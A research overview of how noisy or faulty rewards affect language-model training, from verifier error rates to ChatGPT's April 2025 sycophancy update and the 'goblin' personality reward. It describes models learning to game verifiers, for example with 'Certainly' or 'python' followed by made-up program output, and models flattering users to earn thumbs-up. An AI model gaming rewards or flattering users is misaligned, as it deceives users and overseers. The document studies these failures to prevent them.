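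Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single model with three scoring layers led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models. Either version works only where the proxies disagree, so neither would reveal an error they had all learned from the same labels.

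## Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

Gao's proxies made errors of many unknown kinds, so the experiments could show that quality fell but not which errors caused it. Other researchers start with a reward they know is correct, usually a verifier for math answers or programs, and add errors they have chosen. They can then vary how often the reward is wrong and which responses it is wrong about.

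Which responses are scored wrongly matters more than how many. A policy may learn to produce a feature, such as a word or a format, that comes with a systematic error, but it cannot learn to cause random errors, because they depend on nothing in the response except its true quality. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can trigger may halt or reverse it.

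### Flipped comparison labels

Suppose someone reverses each label in a preference dataset with probability ε. If a share P of people prefer A to B, the share of labels that favour A becomes

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

At ε = 0.2, a 73% preference looks like a 64% preference, and the gap between the fitted scores falls from 1 to 0.57. A 99% preference looks like 79%, and the gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35. Large gaps shrink most, but A still scores higher than B as long as ε is below 0.5.

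More data can make up for these flips. The flips multiply each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect a preference grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.2, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels as without flips.

Label flips concentrated on one kind of pair can reverse how the reward model ranks the answers in those pairs, even if flips are rare overall. Suppose raters flip their labels on 60% of the pairs in which the worse answer sounds more confident. On those pairs, a 73% preference for the better answer becomes 45%, and the reward model learns to score the confident answer higher. More labels with the same pattern of flips would reinforce this error.

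### Noisy weights

Weighted fine-tuning gives each response the weight exp(score/β). Suppose each score contains an independent error e, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The weight becomes

exp((r + e)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(e/β)

The factor exp(e/β) averages exp(σ²/(2β²)) for every response, so the relative weights of good and bad responses are right on average. But a few responses with lucky errors now carry most of the weight, and training learns from fewer examples in effect. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). The noise multiplies it by

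exp(σ²/β²) / exp(2σ²/β²) = exp(−σ²/β²)

This factor is 0.37 when σ = β and 0.02 when σ = 2β, so 1,000 responses are worth about 370 in the first case and 18 in the second. A small β makes training sensitive to small errors. At β = 0.1, errors of 0.2 points waste 98% of the sample.

The relative weights are right only if σ is the same for all responses. If the reward model is accurate on short answers but has errors of σ = 2β on long ones, the long answers get on average 7.4 times the weight they should, even though their errors average zero. A method that exponentiates scores therefore favours responses with noisier scores.

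### Selecting the highest score

Best-of-n tends to pick responses that are both good and lucky. If quality and error follow independent bell curves with variances s² and σ², a response that scores t points above average has an expected quality of

t × s² / (s² + σ²)

above average. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The best of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 points above average, in standard deviations of quality, and is really 1.25 points better. Error-free scores would have gained 1.77, so selection still achieves 71% of the possible improvement.

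With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, the real gain can disappear. Suppose a reward model scores responses perfectly, except that it gives one in 1,000, chosen at random, an enormous score:

| Responses drawn (n) | Chance of drawing an inflated response | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

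With 10,000 draws, the winner is almost always an inflated response, which is no better on average than one drawn at random. A smooth heavy-tailed distribution would have the same effect more gradually. Random errors like these can wipe out the gain, but only errors that favour bad responses can make the result worse than the starting policy.

Some training methods limit the influence of extreme scores. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method and an experiment that added noise to the rewards for mathematics problems. The noise came from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no average. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.5% on a competition test with the new method and 22.5% with standard training. The two methods differed in two components, so this comparison does not show how much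 the robust estimator contributed.

### Yes-or-no rewards

A verifier usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let FP be its false positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts, and FN its false negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects. Correct responses earn 1 − FN on average and wrong ones earn FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so only this difference matters, and the learning signal is J times as strong as with a perfect verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. These rates give a J of 0.90 for a rule-based checker and 0.50 for a language model acting as verifier. The checker's errors were all false negatives, while false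 positives made up two-thirds of the language model's combined error rate.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory in which the sign of J determines where training ends up and its size determines only how fast it gets there. If J is positive, the policy eventually becomes as good as it would have with correct rewards. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Experiments with Python problems broadly agreed with the theory. But real runs have limited time, and Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. False positives therefore did somewhat more harm than J alone predicts.

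A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Suppose a policy initially answers correctly 20% of the time. With β = 0.5 and a perfect verifier, the ideal policy under the penalty is correct 65% of the time. At J = 0.2, correct answers earn on average only 0.2 more than wrong ones, and the ideal policy is correct just 27% of the time, however long training lasts. Dividing β by five would bring this back to 65%, but the developer would have to know J.

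### Rewards flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. They reversed the reward on a random share of the questions, giving wrong answers 1 and correct answers 0. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to 75.9% with correct rewards, and to 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of questions, where J is zero.

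With 40% of rewards reversed, the learning signal was a fifth as strong, yet the best score fell by less than four points. The best score can come from any point in a run, so it makes unstable runs look better than they were. The result also depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from correct rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed. J was still 0.4, which according to the theory should only have slowed its learning.

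Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on short programming problems. Their verifier ran three tests on each program, and the reward was the share it passed. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage,

A = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

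GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal.

Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for a group with probability p, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. Qwen3-8B scored 89.0% with correct rewards. Its average score stayed within a point of that up to p = 0.2, was 2.0 points lower at p = 0.3, and dropped substantially at p = 0.4. They tested on only 90 problems with a few runs per setting, and at p = 0.2 the 95% confidence interval for the change in score ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

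Reversing the rewards for individual responses did more harm than reversing them for every response to a question. With 10% reversed, the best score averaged 86.4% with individual reversals and 89.1% with whole-question reversals. The first figure comes from only two runs, but a second model showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They chose to reverse whole questions because they thought errors on individual responses would only slow training.

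The formula for the advantage suggests a reason. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which has the right sign whenever p is below 0.5. If every response in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that group, whether or not the rewards are reversed. But if the verifier accepts one of those wrong responses by mistake, that response gets a higher reward than the others, and training makes it more likely. Such errors have no consistent direction, but they add noise to every update.

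### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on the same task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that they could make wrong in chosen ways. Each trained model then answered 500 new questions, 16 times each:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
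|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

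Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors lowered Qwen's final score by at most a few points but lowered OLMo's more, especially when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers. Rejecting answers in one format did little harm because the models could learn to use another.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, so the rewards provided no further training signal and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models learned to write a program, which they could not run, and then make up its output. Each reward for the word also reinforced this way of answering, until the models had almost entirely lost the ability to solve the problems.

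Egashira and colleagues then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed with the correct reward, of the responses containing that phrase. It is positive if those responses are usually better than others to the same question. Four of their examples show how it interacts with frequency:

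| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses at the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Rewarding phrases that tend to accompany correct arithmetic led to a plateau, whether the phrases were common or rare. Rewarding phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers was disastrous if the phrases were common. "Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the model rewarded for it learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but half as common, and the model learned to do the arithmetic correctly without using the phrase.

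The verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of the outcome. The "python" verifier made few mistakes at first because few responses contained the word. J was close to 1, then fell towards 0 as the policy learned to use it. In another test, one verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, and another only if they were too low. Each made fewer errors than a verifier that accepted both, but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. One-sided rewards probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

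Even very frequent false negatives could be harmless in the long run. One verifier rejected everything written in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at the start. Qwen switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic late. OLMo got past the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words. But a policy can't find a workaround if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, because it then gets no signal there.

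Whether a trigger does harm also depends on how reliably it works and on the policy being trained. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but partly recovered. At 50%, neither model exploited it. Once a policy solves more than half the problems correctly, it earns more reward by solving them than by using a trigger that works half the time. The same faulty verifier did no harm to a version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions, because that version never wrote "python" during training.

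The experiments used one narrow task and errors that the researchers had designed. But a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and Gupta and Joshi list several cases in which policies found and exploited errors that nobody had planted in automated judges. Natural errors do not always lead to such exploitation. In another study they describe, programming tests accepted some faulty programs, which inflated the training reward, but these errors did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

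### "Good enough" or "destructive"

The title of Plesner's paper calls an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang, in a paper from the same year, call noisy data "destructive". The two teams added different kinds of errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

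Plesner's flips pushed the policy in a different direction each time, so they largely cancelled out. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, one the model already tends to make. But wrong reference answers don't offer a trigger that works on every question, which is probably why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

This distinction explains most, but not all, of the conflict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar corruption. For each affected problem, the researchers drew 96 responses and made the most common wrong answer the new reference. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. Both were trained on the same kind of error, so the difference must come from the models.

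Random errors can also lower scores substantially. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips reduced them by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping, the usual cap on how much one update can change a response's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test.

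In one of Cai's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also got worse despite a positive J. Its average accuracy on six tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats, so J was 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for the others. The verifier always gave the same verdict on a given response, so repeated attempts could not average out its mistakes.

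Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. When they replaced the programming tests with a language model that guessed whether each test would pass, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, each from a single run. The smaller verifier was clearly not good enough. "Good enough" fairly describes moderate random errors when the policy is capable and training is long enough, but a developer cannot assume that a real verifier's errors are random.

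### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a 2025 competition.

J is zero for random rewards, so the policy should not have improved. There are three competing explanations:

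- **Clipping.** Random pushes should cancel out, but the cap on each update may leave a small net push towards what the model already does most. Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to help with mathematics.
- **Memorised tests.** Qwen may have seen the test problems before, in which case almost any training could help it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains.
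- **Existing ability.** The model may already be good at this kind of task and need little guidance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that both Qwen and Llama models improved with random rewards on some logic tasks they were already good at, but not on harder ones. Memorised mathematics tests cannot explain Llama's gains on logic tasks.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The explanations could all be partly right. Each makes experiments with noisy rewards harder to interpret. Qwen's 72.0% with 40% of rewards reversed is less impressive if a related model can get most of the gain from rewards that carry no information. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

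In a related test, Lv and colleagues gave Qwen 0.025 points for each of 40 phrases such as "we know that", whether or not its answer was correct. It reached 70.2% on MATH-500. Later in training, it kept rechecking its work until it hit the length limit before giving an answer, and accuracy fell. Much like the triggers with a positive conditional advantage, the phrases helped until the policy began to overproduce them. The researchers conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning the model already learned in pretraining. However, they had collected the phrases from a model trained on correct rewards, so the phrases may have carried some information about what leads to correct answers.

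### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows FP and FN can undo random errors on average. Cai's backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction also adds noise, because it divides by J, which is 1 minus the two error rates. If the verifier misjudges 40% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones, the corrected rewards are 3 and −2, and training needs many more responses to average out the noise.

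The forward correction needs only FN. It weights the update for an accepted response by FN and for a rejected one by FN − 1. With the same error rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong one has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore moves in the right direction by making wrong answers less likely, without dividing by J.

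Both corrections must come after GRPO computes its advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel any earlier shift or rescaling.

To estimate how often a rule-based checker rejected correct answers during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. They assumed that every answer the checker accepted was correct. Combined with the forward correction, this estimate raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone, for four models. Using a language model as the only verifier gave lower accuracy than the checker for all four, and left one of them worse than before training.

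The corrections tolerate some mistakes in the estimated error rates. In Cai's tests, such mistakes barely affected the forward correction, but overestimating the rates made the backward correction unstable because the divisor became too small. Both corrections also worked when errors depended on the format, raising the 17.6% result in that experiment to more than 31%. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) proposes another method that assumes a given noise level, and reports a trade-off between learning speed and stability.

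According to Gupta and Joshi, neither of Cai's corrections has been tested on a false positive that the policy can trigger at will. A fixed error rate would describe such an error poorly, because the rate rises towards 100% as the policy learns. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates. It does not identify which questions have a wrong reference, and only rechecking the references worked.

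Using a correct verifier occasionally is a more direct remedy. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, the plateaus mostly became delays. They needed it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The models usually kept producing the triggers but learned to combine them with correct arithmetic, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and all the training signal came from the correct one.

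### From verifiers to reward models

Random errors in training labels become systematic errors in the reward model. Suppose a rare feature, such as a particular emoji, appears in only five training pairs, always in the worse response. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, there is a 6% chance that at least three of the five are wrong and the reward model learns to favour the emoji. With 1,000 such features, it would learn to favour about 58 of them, and a policy can exploit each one. This fits the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues, in which randomly flipping labels made overoptimisation worse.

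Another experiment by Lv and colleagues is the closest direct test of how well training tolerates noise from a learned reward model. They saved a reward model at three points in its training, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% on people's judgements of helpfulness, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B with each version for 200 steps. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts, and human evaluators broadly agreed with its judgements. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% version by 25%.

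Moderate inaccuracy was therefore tolerable here too, though less so than in mathematics. But the less accurate versions' scores were also closer together, with variances of 0.19, 0.12 and 0.07. Razin and colleagues showed that low variance by itself slows training, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of inaccuracy. The experiment also stopped after 200 steps, and a longer run might have given the policies time to find each version's systematic errors.

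Lv and colleagues partly repaired the weakest reward model by adding a small bonus for reasoning phrases whenever it gave a low score, which narrowed the 25% gap to 8%. The bonus applied only to the trained model's reasoning, not its final answer, so it did not directly encourage stock phrases in what the user would read. They had no comparable remedy for responses that a reward model scores too high. That error is more dangerous because training makes such responses more common.

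Corrections based on error rates can work with learned reward models when the task has correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics after El Mansouri and colleagues estimated reward models' error rates on a set of labelled answers. For open-ended helpfulness, developers rarely have such a set, and a disagreement between raters is not necessarily an error. Suppose 64% of people sincerely prefer A to B. A developer who wrongly assumes that 20% of the labels are random mistakes, and inverts the flip formula, will conclude that 73% prefer A. The same correction would make a sincere 80% majority look unanimous.

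No method in Gupta and Joshi's review handled random errors, unexploited systematic errors and exploitable ones together. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can compute the true reward and detect when a policy is exploiting errors instead of solving the task.

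## Two faulty reward signals in ChatGPT: thumbs-up data and the "Nerdy" personality

In the experiments with corrupted rewards, researchers planted the errors and knew where to look for the damage. With ChatGPT, OpenAI twice noticed a behaviour first and then searched its own training for a reward that could have caused it. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot more flattering, and from that November the company noticed it mentioning goblins in answers about ordinary subjects.

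### The update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model.

The faulty update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), recounts how the chatbot told a user who jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal that the plan had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

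The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

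### How a useful signal can change the winner

Suppose a developer adds a thumbs score, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, to an existing reward:

total = primary score + w × thumbs score

The table gives invented scores for a better and a worse response to each of three requests. A positive lead means the better response wins.

| Request | Better response (primary, thumbs) | Worse response (primary, thumbs) | Lead at w = 0 | Lead at w = 0.5 | Lead at w = 1 |
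|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Find a menu setting | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Judge a business idea | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The thumbs score helps with the menu setting. The primary reward gives a higher score to a well-written answer about a menu that no longer exists, but users discover the mistake as soon as they try it. With the business idea, users prefer the flattering response, which wins once w exceeds 0.67. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which response wins, so doubling the thumbs weight has the same effect as halving the primary weight.

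Flattery becomes more common well before the flattering response outscores the candid one. If the two responses are equally likely at the start, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 flatters 12% of the time with w = 0, 38% with w = 0.5 and 73% with w = 1. A developer who checked only which response scored higher would miss the increase at w = 0.5, because the candid response still scores higher there.

Small changes that pass testing individually can also cause a failure when combined. Suppose the candid response leads by 0.20 points, and three changes each shift the scores 0.08 points towards flattery. Any one of them raises the share of flattering responses from 12% to 23%. If their effects add up, all three raise it to 60%. OpenAI reported a similar pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

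Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for training to increase agreement with users' false beliefs. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with such a belief. Under the ideal policy, this share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. In light training, with a large β, this depends on which kind of response has the higher average score. In heavy training, a few very high scores can decide the outcome.

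For example, suppose half of the starting policy's responses correct the user and score 0.5. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0.3 while 10% score 1, for an average of 0.37. Training at β = 1 lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 47%, but training at β = 0.1 raises it to 94%. A developer who tested the reward only with light training (β = 1) would conclude that it discouraged flattery.

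Shapira and colleagues often found rewards that favoured agreement, and these changed the policy's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose reducing the reward for agreeing responses just enough to stop agreement rising above its starting level. To do this, a developer must be able to recognise when a response endorses a false belief.

### Heart reactions at Meta

OpenAI described the effect of its added reward only in words, but Meta has published the reward weights and results for a similar system. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a response with a heart, which happens to about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions, and 0,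 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so each response got a score from only one reward, and the weights set how much each kind of training counted.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. If one message in 1,000 received a heart before, the larger gain would be about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores on the helpfulness and safety rewards fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Optimising too hard for hearts also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave hearts when a conversation ends warmly.

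The reward model had looked very reliable beforehand because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show what would happen when it trained one that way.

The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely like. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. OpenAI's primary signal had apparently counteracted flattery in the same way. This approach depends on the balance between the rewards, which a later change to any of them can upset.

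### Why OpenAI's tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause and responses to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. The company's written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it.

The A/B test, a small trial with users, compared the new version with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It was a poor check on the added reward, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would do well in a trial that counted them. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

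According to OpenAI, some of its testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Three employees told the newspaper, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, the company released the update because the user data looked good.

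Within days, many users said publicly that they hated the update. People who complain in public are self-selected, so the backlash does not prove that most users disliked it, but it did reveal a fault that the trial's totals had hidden. A user may enjoy one flattering response and find the twentieth irritating or untrustworthy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

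OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. In some cases, it planned to offer volunteers an early trial. These changes address the decision to override the testers.

OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training is harder to assess. The faulty update also did well on return visits, so a developer that measured long-term satisfaction by how often people came back might have approved it again. OpenAI doesn't promise in either of its accounts to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

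### Later evidence about the cause

OpenAI called the explanation it published on 2 May 2025 an "early assessment". It did not publish the weights or report results from retraining the model without one of the changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November that teams inside the company had identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This finding supports the original explanation but comes from the same internal investigation.

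The added reward can't be the whole explanation, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before, and it remained the default until the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it in August. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version flatter people. OpenAI may also have used the clicks in other ways before then, since it describes them in its shorter account as an ordinary part of how it teaches models.

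Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that people's taste for validation depends on how a developer asks them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses validated users in three sets of human comparisons. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less so:

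| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are small, and many of the larger ones arose where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, users favoured validation most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and its open voting is the closest of the three to thumbs data. If OpenAI's primary signal came from people given detailed instructions, it could well have discouraged flattery that ordinary users rewarded, but the company has not said how it built that signal.

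The update also changed memory, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. So memory might have increased sycophancy even if the rewards had stayed the same.

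### The reward for goblins

ChatGPT also lets users choose a personality. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" option described a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI used a separate reward to teach models this style, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how that reward also encouraged metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

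OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not look for the cause until mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4.

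The second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it. This linked the problem to the personality but didn't establish the cause, because a prompt that demands playful language might produce more goblins without any faulty reward.

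To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company did not publish how much higher the scores were.

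Comparing responses to the same task controls for differences between tasks, but the responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again, but its post does not describe such a test. Whether the reward favoured the word itself or a style that came with it matters less for fixing the problem, because training on that reward would make goblins more common either way.

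### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 2 to 6 per 100 responses with the prompt, they might also have tripled from 2 to 6 per 10,000 responses without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update made for one can change the other.

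Reusing the model's outputs could spread the habit. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses that earlier models wrote. If some of those responses mention goblins, the new model learns to imitate them without any reward, and its own outputs can then enter the next round of training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were justified. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but goblins were more common in its responses than in GPT-5.4's.

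Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small language models on examples of four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each trained model learned one habit under one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then tested it under other prompts. They defined narrowness as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

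Before training, the researchers also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Habits learned under prompts that moved it further were more likely to stay confined to those prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The correlation between how far a prompt moved the activity and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

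With a playful prompt, narrowness was about 62 percentage points for goblins but only 26 for confirming a user's wrong solution. The smaller gap could mean sycophancy spreads more easily, or the model learned it less strongly. The large gap for goblins is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because a habit can grow by the same proportion under every prompt and still be much more common under one. These models learned from examples rather than rewards, so the experiment is closer to the reuse of outputs than to the original Nerdy training.

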